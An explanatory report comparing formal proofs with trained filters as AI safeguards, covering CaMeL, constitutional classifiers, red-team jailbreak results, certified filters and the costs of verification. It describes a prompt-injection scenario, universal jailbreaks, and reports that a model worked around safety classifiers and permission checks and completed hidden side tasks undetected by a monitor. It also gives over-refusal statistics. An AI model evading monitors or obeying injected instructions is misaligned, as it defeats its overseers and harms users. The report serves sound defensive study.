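Tegmark and Omohundro want to apply this to machines as well as programs. Chips would run only code that carries a proof that it meets its specification. Other devices would contain a *provable contract*, their term for secure hardware that checks a formal rule before the device acts. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. The design software would have to prove that the virus was safe for humans, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would not run without a proof of safety, and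 the chips would not run uncertified AI programs.

They expect that most powerful systems with such proofs won't be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. AI would instead discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs. People would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI.

No AI system can do what is provably impossible, but a proof only shows that something is impossible in a mathematical model. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but a thief who logs in with a stolen password meets that specification. They also say that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AI systems will very likely find a way in. However, the complexity results for neural networks suggest that a system can be safe even if its proof is too long for anyone to find.

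### The case against proofs about the world

Critics of these proposals point out that proofs apply to symbols, not to physical objects. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that its software wouldn't fail from certain internal errors. This didn't prove that the landing would succeed, since a broken transistor could have ruined it. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. If that is right, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

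Their next premise is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would mean simulating human bodies for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because a real photograph shown out of context can mislead people.

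Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a similar argument in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that proving a DNA synthesizer's products safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what all human DNA does, and they keep finding molecules in the body whose function they can't explain. The proof would also require quantum chemistry calculations far larger than anyone can do. He adds that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches the world.

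Even a perfect model would need data about the initial state of what it models. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. Mapping a whole brain in the same detail would take about 1.4 million petabytes and would describe only one person.

Critics also doubt that AI will remove these obstacles in time. AI helps most with writing proofs, but building models and collecting data are harder, and an AI system that could do all of this might already be dangerous. This part of the argument has weakened since critics made it in 2024, because AI systems have improved quickly and can now help with models too, although they still can't work out the contents of a cell that nobody has measured.

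Finally, a customer who is given a proof about a DNA synthesizer can't easily tell whether the proof describes the machine she has. The manufacturer could have made a mistake or added a backdoor, and she might have to take the machine apart to find out. With a chatbot on a distant server, she can't inspect anything. Critics conclude from these premises that strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats aren't achievable in the near future.

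### What defenders can answer

This conclusion is convincing for many of the broadest proposals, but a guarantee doesn't always need a full simulation. An undisturbed pendulum's starting energy determines the highest point it can reach, however long it swings. Nobody knows of such a law for the effect of a DNA sequence on human health, so this argument works better for machines than for biology.

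Defenders also propose much narrower targets. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time. A synthesizer could compare every order with a list of dangerous sequences. Proving that it never makes anything on the list requires no model of the human body, but the guarantee wouldn't cover Großmann's new pathogen until someone added it to the list. Critics who discuss only the broad version miss this option, but defenders did propose the broad version too. Tegmark and Omohundro ask for proofs that designs are safe for humans.

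*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible and warns that a proof could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate in ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. But they accept that the laws of physics aren't enough, because whether a molecule is toxic, for example, also depends on details of human cells that people have to learn from observation.

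Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because an attacker can pick one plan whose effects are easy to predict, while a verifier has to judge every plan it receives. The verifier could reject all the plans it can't judge, but it would then reject many useful ones.

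A more modest defence is that a theorem can help even when people are unsure of its assumptions. Suppose a system is proven safe if ten assumptions hold, and each has at most a 1% chance of being false. The chance that any is false is then at most 10%, so the system has at least a 90% chance of being safe. Engineers can test the assumptions one at a time and regulators can challenge them, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider an important benefit. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time listing threats directly and asking whether each is a real problem.

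Listing assumptions helps only if people notice the ones that matter. For example, mathematicians often treat training as a smooth slide downhill. If the error is x², a smooth slide always ends at x = 0. A real program moves in steps, each replacing x with x − 2sx, where s is the step size. If s is 1.1, each step turns x into −1.2x, which is further from 0. A correct theorem about the smooth slide therefore wouldn't describe this program.

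### What happened to ARIA's programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed these ideas with £59 million through a programme called Safeguarded AI. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in the physical world under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to let powerful AI act only through a verified "gatekeeper". One part of the programme would build tools for world models and proofs, another would train AI systems to use the tools, and a third would apply them. In April 2025, the University of Oxford reported that nine teams were starting work on applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

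ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In late 2025, shortly before applications closed, it cancelled its selection of a team for the training part. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explains that each leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought AI companies would soon develop many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for training to the tools.

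It also cancelled a planned second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original demonstrations assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and the speed of progress had proved this wrong. Ammann adds in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. She has replaced Dalrymple as director, and he now advises the programme.

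In 2026, ARIA chose eight cybersecurity projects to share £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertises another £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team for security products that AI will verify and a red team will attack. The deadline is 31 October 2026.

The tools are still being built, and the programme ends in late 2027. Ammann describes a database shared by many AI agents, in which an agent can make some changes only if it supplies a proof that they are valid. People would concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions. One of the earlier teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains, and is now testing its ideas with companies.

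ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and doesn't say that modelling the physical world was too hard. Still, the new focus is on an area where specifications are easier to write, and energy grids and epidemics are now later goals. Ammann also lists two of the critics' concerns as open problems, namely how to show that a proof applies to the system in question and how to decide which risks are acceptable.

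### Shields and barrier certificates

Engineers can avoid defining harm if they know which states of a machine they want to rule out. A *shield* is a program that stops an agent from taking any action that could later make such a state unavoidable. For the storm-water tank, engineers would work backwards from the 100 cm limit. The water can rise 3 cm while the pump starts, so the agent must start it before the water passes 97 cm. Waiting another hour can add a further 3 cm, so the agent may wait only if the water is at 94 cm or below. If it tries to wait at 95 cm, the shield starts the pump.

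Engineers can calculate these limits before the agent makes any plans, and the limits apply to whatever it does. The agent can be a network of any size and can even be learning by trial and error. The guarantee fails if rain exceeds 3 cm an hour or the water gauge is wrong.

*Barrier certificates* provide similar guarantees for systems that change continuously. A barrier certificate is a function that is positive in every forbidden state, zero or negative in every starting state, and unable to rise above zero as the system moves. The system can therefore never get from a starting state to a forbidden one.

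Take a cart on a spring with friction. If x is its position and v its velocity, suppose that x changes at the rate v and v changes at the rate −x − v. The cart starts with x² + v² at most 1, and there is a wall at x = 2. Let B = x² + v² − 1. At the start, B is at most 0, and at the wall it is at least 3. Its rate of change is

$$2xv + 2v(-x - v) = -2v^2$$

which is never positive, so B never rises and the cart never hits the wall. This one line of algebra covers every permitted start and all future time, without simulating the cart's path.

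People may be unable to find such a function by hand for a complicated machine. Ammann describes training a second neural network to serve as the certificate instead. A verifier must then prove that this network meets the three conditions, which requires methods like those used for the aircraft networks.

### Verified code and permissions

Software is easier to prove things about than a human body because people write its rules. Engineers have proven that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained red-team attacks on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. But Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort behind such proofs as gargantuan, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the hardware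 they run on.

For AI agents, the most useful proofs of this kind concern permissions. If an operating system gives an agent access to one folder and no network connection, a proof about the operating system can show that the agent has no permitted way to send files elsewhere. The proof holds whichever model controls the agent. However, an assistant that answers email needs both the user's files and a network connection, so denying either one would make it useless.

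### What CaMeL guarantees

An email assistant is vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the assistant reads. For example, a user might ask her assistant to forward the plumber's latest invoice to her accountant, while an email in her inbox contains a hidden instruction to send all her invoices to a stranger. An ordinary agent reads the hidden instruction together with the user's request and may follow it.

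Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL to prevent this, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One language model receives the user's request but none of the emails, and writes a short program that finds the invoice, looks up the accountant's address and sends the message. A second model reads the emails and extracts the details the program needs, but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and the people allowed to see it. Before each action, it checks these labels against a set of security rules.

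CaMeL prevents untrusted data from adding steps to the program or sending information anywhere the rules forbid. The hidden text could trick the second model into extracting the wrong invoice, but it couldn't create a new step that emails a stranger. If the program took the accountant's address from an email, the hidden text could change the address. The label would show that the address came from an untrusted source, and a suitable rule would block the message or ask the user to confirm it.

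On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under this kind of attack, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in place, while an undefended system solved 84%. Some tasks fit the design badly because the assistant can't know what steps to take until it has read the data. For example, a user who says "do what my boss asks in her last email" wants the assistant to take instructions from data that CaMeL keeps out of the program.

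The guarantee also depends on the security rules and on the interpreter, which could have bugs. Großmann cites 2026 research arguing that fixed rules for agents either let through attacks that manipulate the context or block legitimate requests. If CaMeL asks for confirmation too often, users may start to approve everything. Information can also leak indirectly, for example through the number of times a program contacts an outside server.

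CaMeL doesn't check whether text is true or harmless. If a user asks for a summary of a web page, an attacker who controls the page can make the summary false without changing any of the program's steps. If a user asks how to make a nerve agent, the request comes from the only source CaMeL trusts, and answering it wouldn't break any rule about where data may go.

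## How do deployed filters work, and how reliable are they?

Rules about data and permissions can't prevent harmful answers, so developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests and surround the models with filters that classify text by its meaning. This combination stops far more attacks than refusal training alone, but almost all the evidence for this comes from tests.

### The layers of a deployed system

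Refusal training changes the model itself, and its results vary from one release to the next. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Anthropic reports that in cybersecurity tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the new model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

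A classifier outside the model reads each prompt and can block it before the model answers. Users expect to see text immediately, so a second classifier scores the answer after each token instead of waiting for the end. The system cuts the answer off when the score passes a threshold.

A *probe* is a filter that needs much less computation than a separate classifier because it reads the model's activations, the numbers the model already computes as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

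Other safeguards work after the model has answered. Anthropic pays outsiders to report *jailbreaks*, which are attacks that get a model past its safeguards, and has procedures for responding quickly to new ones. It also monitors what its models do inside the company. This monitoring found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks. Together with a few similar cases, these made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. But in a test of whether the model could carry out a hidden side task, Mythos 5.1 succeeded undetected 13.9% of the time when it reasoned before acting and 22% when it didn't. The monitor in this test used Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind Anthropic's main system for reviewing activity afterwards.

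When the filters flag a request to Fable 5.1, most interfaces send it to Opus 4.8 for an answer instead of refusing it. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser filters, and only vetted people and organizations can use it directly.

OpenAI describes a similar combination for Astra: refusal training, further protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop unauthorized activity. The company says the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. It bases this on tests run after the attack, when it already knew what the safeguards had to stop.

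### From written rules to a trained classifier

Among developers, Anthropic has published the most detail about its filters. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues describe the original version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They began with a "constitution" that lists harmful and harmless kinds of content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry. The harmless list is essential because a classifier trained only on harmful chemistry could learn to block all chemistry.

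A language model without safety training then writes requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate and rephrase these examples, and an automated red team adds simulated attacks. The developers add a large pool of ordinary text and train the two classifiers on all of this data, starting from existing language models. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real cases. However, the rules don't settle every borderline case, so the model's examples partly determine what each rule means in practice.

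It is difficult to train a classifier to judge unfinished answers, because each label describes a whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one goes on to explain how to make a poison. Ordinary training pushes the score for the shared paragraph towards 0.5, because half the examples that begin this way have the label "harmful". For the probe in the 2026 version, Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position t in the text its own weight in the training error:

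$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

Here z̄ₜ is the probe's raw score, averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and τ, which the developers set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. If the raw score is −4 at one position in the harmless paragraph and 4 at one position in the instructions, the two weights are about 0.03% and 99.97%. The probe can therefore rate the paragraph as harmless with almost no increase in its training loss.

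The averaging stops a single odd token from setting off an alarm. If fifteen tokens each have a raw score of −4 and one has a score of 12, the average is −3, which corresponds to a 5% probability of harm. Without averaging, the odd token would push the probability to almost 100%.

### What the 2025 tests found

Sharma and colleagues focused on *universal jailbreaks*, attacks that work on most questions in a dangerous field. Someone trying to make a weapon needs reliable answers to many questions. If a project has ten steps and he has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each, his chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. This calculation treats the steps as independent and ignores what he could learn elsewhere. The developers make a similar calculation but present it only as an illustration.

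The developers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. The test had ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted as a success if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 submitted reports showed success on all ten questions, though nine showed success on more than six. The developers think many of these successes exploited the grading and gave little real help. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product.

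The test also uncovered a bug in the software around the classifiers that let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Because of this bug, one report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak.

The developers then built a practical version that covered only chemical weapons. They tested it on 5,681 attacks of kinds left out of the training data. The guarded model blocked 95%, while the same model with only refusal training blocked 14%. The filters raised the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.55 points.

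The success rates depend heavily on which attacks the developers chose. On a sample of prompts from the human red team, attacks succeeded against different levels of protection at these rates:

| Protection | Successful attacks on the human red team's prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and prompt classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

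Refusal training alone let through 14% of these attacks, compared with 86% in the other test, which the developers had limited to attacks that worked on an unguarded model. The human red team had often changed the questions to get past the filters, probably so much that even an unguarded model's answers were no longer harmful. The two classifiers still made a large difference in both tests. But the 95% figure comes from a fixed list of attacks, and no human red team tried to break the practical version in these experiments.

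### What changed in 2026

The original system classified prompts and answers separately, and further testing showed that attackers could exploit this. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an *exchange classifier*, which evaluates each answer together with its prompt. It can detect text that looks harmless by itself but is harmful in context.

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the older pair, so the developers put a classifier that needs less computation in front of it. Suppose the first classifier uses 1 unit of computation per exchange and the exchange classifier uses 3. If the first screens everything and passes on 10%, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units. In the final system, a probe does the screening with almost no computation and passes on 5.5%, so the average is about 0.17 units. That is about an eighth of what the two classifiers use, which matches the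 saving the developers report.

When an exchange reaches the expensive classifier, the system combines both raw scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, which corresponds to a 44% probability of harm. With a threshold of 50%, the combination would not flag this as harmful, although the probe alone would. On a collection of recorded attacks, the combination worked better than either part alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes.

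The developers tested four systems with human red teams. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

| System | Computation compared with the older pair | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
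| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cheap and expensive classifiers | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

If the older pair adds about a quarter to the computation needed to run a model, as in the 2025 test, the final system adds less than 1%. The final system's refusal rate is 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from 2025, but in their own comparison the older pair refused only 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than the 2025 figure suggests.

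The evidence that the final system is harder to break is also weaker than the table suggests. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. The attempts also weren't independent, and the systems protected different models.

No participant in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the system that combines low-compute and high-compute classifiers. Experts working outside the programme did, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Whether a red team finds an attack therefore depends partly on who is in it.

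Getting past a filter can also make the model less useful. One attack that the developers studied reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. Since the drop differed so much between the two, a future attack might reduce accuracy much less.

Anthropic now uses this design against cyberattacks as well. In Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic, and a separate language model helps decide whether to block the conversations the probe flags. The filters caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's own coverage test, so the test can't show whether later versions are better. The company says breaking through these safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible. OpenAI has also used two stages, with a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology for a closer check.

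### Rare harm and false alarms

Filters have to find a very small number of harmful requests among a very large number of ordinary ones. Suppose 10 million requests include 100 harmful ones, and a filter catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, c is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it flags, the share of alarms that are real is

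$$\frac{ch}{ch + f(1-h)}$$

If the filter caught all 100 harmful requests, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half the alarms to be real, the filter could flag no more than about one harmless request in 105,000.

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system just refuses to answer, about one user request in a thousand is refused needlessly. If employees spend five minutes reviewing each alarm, they need about 840 hours to find the 95 real cases. If the company closes an account after every alarm, about 99% of those closures are mistakes.

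A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the first check raises about 95 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, and the second keeps 95% of the true alarms but only 1% of the false ones, about 90 true and 100 false alarms remain. Almost half are then real. But if the second check flags the same harmless requests as the first, the false alarms remain too. This is why it helps that Anthropic's probe and classifier disagree more often than two classifiers do.

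Developers can measure false alarms fairly well by running the filter on ordinary traffic. Measuring what share of real attacks it catches is much harder, because they can't count harmful requests that nobody noticed. A catch rate such as 95% usually comes from testing the filter on attacks that the developers collected or wrote themselves.

An average rate also doesn't show which users are refused most often. In the 2025 tests, the increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. If false alarms affect 0.05% of all requests, but all of them occur in the 1% of requests about chemistry, the filter wrongly refuses 5% of chemistry requests.

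Cybersecurity has the same problem, because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. In July 2026, Anthropic began letting Claude Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code, while still blocking searches in compiled programs, which attackers use more often. Fable 5.1 follows the same rule. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the filters triggered in 5% of cases on a benchmark called FrontierBench, down from 42%, apparently for the earlier Fable 5. But the rule is only a rough guide to people's intentions, because a defender may have only the compiled program and an attacker can read the source code of any open-source project.

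### Can a filter be certified?

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, no filter that uses much less compute than the model can ensure safety. Narrower guarantees for particular filters are still possible.

Kezins and colleagues verify only a filter's last layer because verifying a whole transformer is difficult. The rest of the filter turns a text into a list of numbers x, and the last layer computes the probability of harm as σ(w · x + b), where w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. They trained three filters, ran 10,000 examples of toxic text through each, treated the resulting lists as points, and drew boxes around them. They certify a box if the filter gives every point in it a probability of harm above the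 threshold.

They only have to check one point per box, because σ gives a higher probability whenever its input is higher. If coordinate i lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the lowest raw score in the box is

$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b$$

For example, suppose the weights are 2 and −1, b is 0.5, and the box allows x₁ from 1 to 3 and x₂ from 0 to 2. The raw score is lowest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, where it is 2 − 2 + 0.5 = 0.5 and the probability of harm is 62%. With a threshold of 50%, the filter therefore classifies every point in the box as harmful. If the box extended down to x₁ = 0.5, the lowest raw score would be −0.5, the probability would be 38%, and the certificate would fail. This is interval arithmetic again, but here it gives the exact answer because each input appears only once in the sum.

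The filters were built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, three language models of very different sizes. None of the filters passed, because the boxes contained points that the filter classed as harmless, whether the researchers used one large box or several smaller ones.

One large box drawn around all the toxic examples was bound to fail, because some of those examples already scored far below the threshold. The Llama filter's lowest score was 0.003, and its threshold was 0.80. These scores were enough to show the failure without a verifier.

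Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with bell-shaped clouds of points and calculated how much of each cloud lies above the threshold. When the points follow a bell curve in every direction, their raw scores do too. Suppose the scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 0.80 corresponds to a raw score of 1.39, so about 79% of the cloud lies above it. The table gives the coverage that the researchers calculated, first with the threshold that best balanced missed harm against false alarms, and then with one low enough to catch all 100 toxic texts in a test set:

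| Filter | Coverage, balanced threshold | Coverage, low threshold | Harmless test texts flagged at the low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% | 83 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% | 3 of 100 |
| BERT | 55% | 100% | 59 of 100 |

The two thresholds are the same for Llama. For the other filters, the higher coverage comes at the price of flagging most harmless texts.

These percentages describe the clouds, and results on real texts can be quite different. At the balanced threshold, the BERT filter caught 86 of the 100 toxic test texts, although its certified coverage is only 55%. The Llama filter caught all 100, although its certified coverage is 80%. This may be because the bell curves fit the examples badly. For Llama, the researchers also had to ignore how the numbers vary together, because they had too few examples to estimate this for such a large model.

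A failed certificate doesn't show that an attack exists. Because of the embedding gap, the point that makes the certificate fail may not correspond to any prompt, and nobody can turn that point back into text to check.

Even a successful certificate would not show that a filter is safe, because the regions are only as good as the examples used to draw them. When the researchers drew a single box for the Llama filter around 9,900 toxic texts, it contained only 23% of new toxic texts. A certificate for that box would not cover the other 77%, or requests for weapons, which the examples didn't include. It also would not cover the rest of the filter, which turns an attacker's words into numbers.

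### Guarantees against added text

A guarantee can cover actual prompts if it assumes a limit on how attackers can change them. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who adds up to d tokens to the end of a harmful prompt. Their method, *erase-and-check*, runs a filter on the whole prompt and on each version made by removing between 1 and d tokens from the end. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version.

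Suppose the filter flags "How do I build a bomb?" and an attacker adds three tokens to the question. If d is 5, one of the versions leaves out exactly those three tokens, which gives back the original question, so the method blocks the prompt. This holds whichever tokens the attacker adds and whatever the filter's size or structure.

The method is therefore guaranteed to block at least the share of harmful prompts that the filter catches when nothing is added to them. A filter based on the language model Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 harmful prompts. A smaller model, DistilBERT, which the researchers trained for the task, caught all 120 harmful prompts they tested it on. By the usual sampling bound, that result gives 95% confidence only that it catches at least 97.5% of similar prompts.

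The guarantee doesn't apply if the attacker rewords the request or adds more than d tokens. It also doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter misses in their original form.

Kumar and colleagues extend the method to tokens added in one block anywhere in the prompt and to tokens scattered throughout it, but both take many more checks. When the additions are at the end and d is 20, there are 21 versions to check. When they can be scattered anywhere, the method has to check every way of removing up to d tokens, which gives 768,212 versions for a 30-token prompt if d is 6. In tests with DistilBERT, checking for scattered additions took an average of 0.32 seconds per prompt when d was 2, 4.59 seconds when it was 4, and 28 seconds when it was 6. For a 1,000-token prompt, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ ways to remove six tokens, which is too many to check.

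Checking more versions of a prompt also makes the filter more likely to flag a harmless one. When the method removed up to 20 tokens from the end, it wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and about 2% with DistilBERT. At a rate of 2%, a service with 10 million requests would have about 200,000 false alarms, compared with about 10,000 at a rate of 0.1%.

One of the faster variants checks a random 30% of the versions. It caught more than 90% of the prompts from an automated attack, taking less than 0.03 seconds per prompt. But it can miss the one version that matches the original request, so it lacks the full method's guarantee.

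## Why do developers usually choose filters over proofs?

Developers filter prompts and answers mainly because nobody can write a precise definition of harm, and a filter can learn an approximate one from examples. But they also rely on tests instead of proofs for properties they could specify, such as whether an agent can escape an isolated environment. For those properties, the cost of proofs and companies' incentives matter more. A few other industries have paid for proofs, and their records show when the expense was worthwhile.

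### What proofs have cost elsewhere

The best-documented case is seL4, a verified operating-system core. A bug in the core can do any kind of damage, because no other software can protect against it. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014), Klein, Andronick and colleagues report that designing and writing seL4 took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5. About nine of those 20.5 person-years went into general tools and methods, so they estimate that the proof for a second, similar kernel would take six person-years.

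The proof links three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what it should do, a more detailed design, and the C program itself. Each step of the proof shows that the more detailed description allows only behavior that the more abstract one also allows. People using the kernel had found 16 bugs in the C program before the second step began in earnest, and the proof uncovered another 144.

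CompCert is a verified compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions for a processor. If S is the original program and C is the translation, its specification is

$$C \Downarrow B \;\Rightarrow\; S \Downarrow B \quad \text{for every behaviour } B$$

where the downward arrow means that a program can behave in the way B. In other words, the translation never does anything that the original couldn't do. This applies only to originals that are free of certain errors, such as reading past the end of a list. According to Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, the compiler and its proof took about three person-years. The specification fits on one line, but the definitions behind it, which state what programs in each language do, take about 4,200 more.

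Independent researchers later tested CompCert and other compilers with randomly generated programs. The seL4 project quotes their finding that six years of processor time turned up no wrong translations by CompCert's development version, while every other compiler they tested produced some.

Intel turned to proofs after 1994, when customers learned that its Pentium processor sometimes divided numbers incorrectly. Replacing the chips cost the company $475 million. Bar Kama and Kaivola report in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) that virtually all Intel Core projects of the previous two decades included comprehensive formal verification of the units that do calculations.

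The most ambitious of these efforts that Intel has described in detail was for the Core i7. A single instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. Engineers therefore simulated the circuit with variables in place of zeros and ones, which turns each output into a formula that covers many inputs at once. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues report in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that the work took about 20 person-years. The whole processor would have taken more than 500 engineers two to three years, so verification was at most about 2% of the total effort.

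| | seL4 | CompCert | Core i7 execution cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | about 10,000 lines of code | 14 translation steps | over 2,700 kinds of basic instruction |
| Specification | what each kernel operation should do | the translation behaves like the original | the correct result of each instruction |
| Work on the proof | 20.5 person-years | about 3 person-years, including the compiler | about 20 person-years |
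| Written proof | 480,000 lines by 2014, including specifications and later security proofs | 42,000 lines, including the compiler | mostly automatic, plus a set of about 800 conditions on the circuit |

All three objects are small compared with the systems around them, and their specifications rarely change. Multiplication, for example, should give the same answer on next year's processor. Failures are also expensive, and Intel had to pay for its own mistake.

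Chip makers still test whole processors by simulation, although it is extremely slow. Intel's simulation of the full Core i7 ran at two or three cycles a second, so one simulation would have needed roughly 30 to 40 years to cover one second of the real chip's operation. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens, 2026) found that only 5% of chip projects got a working design from the first manufactured version, down from 14.4% in 2024, and that verification of all kinds took about half of project time. After decades of experience with proofs, chip makers still don't use them as the main method for a complete chip, even though a chip is much easier to specify than a chatbot's behaviour.

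### Which reasons for preferring filters hold up?

The most convincing reason is that nobody has a formal definition of harm. Writing the two specifications for the seL4 operating system kernel took about seven person-months, or 3% of the work on its proof. Nobody knows how to write such a specification for a proof that a language model never gives harmful advice. By contrast, Anthropic's developers were able to start a filter from rules in ordinary language and have a model generate the training examples.

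People also say filters are easier to update. If attackers find a new trick, developers can add examples and retrain the filter, but a proof about a network's weights no longer applies once those weights change. Updating a proof can take a lot of work. Klein and colleagues needed two or three days to verify small optimizations that took a day to write. One change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify again, because it broke assumptions that other parts of the proof depended on.

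Updating proofs about neural networks would probably be harder still, because ordinary retraining changes weights throughout the network, so engineers couldn't reuse the proof for any part of it. But a proof that an operating system gives an agent no network connection stays valid however the model changes. Filters need updating too. A probe reads the internal numbers of one particular model, so developers have to retrain and retest it for the next one. Ease of updating is therefore a good reason to prefer filters to proofs about weights, but not to proofs about the surrounding software.

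Filters also produce measurable results quickly. Anthropic's first public test took an estimated 4,720 hours of attackers' time, or a little over two person-years, and revealed both successful attacks and an unacceptable rate of refusals. That estimate doesn't include the work of building the filter. AI companies don't seem to have published how many person-years their filters take, so outsiders can't fully compare them with the 20 person-years for seL4.

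Kaivola and colleagues describe how this advantage can mislead managers. When engineers test a design thoroughly, the tests find most of the bugs and get most of the credit. The remaining few are in unusual corners of the design, where only a thorough, costly proof will find them. A little formal verification then finds nothing new, and a lot finds only a few bugs, so either looks like a poor investment. Managers at an AI company could easily reach the same conclusion about proofs, even if the few remaining failures were the most dangerous.

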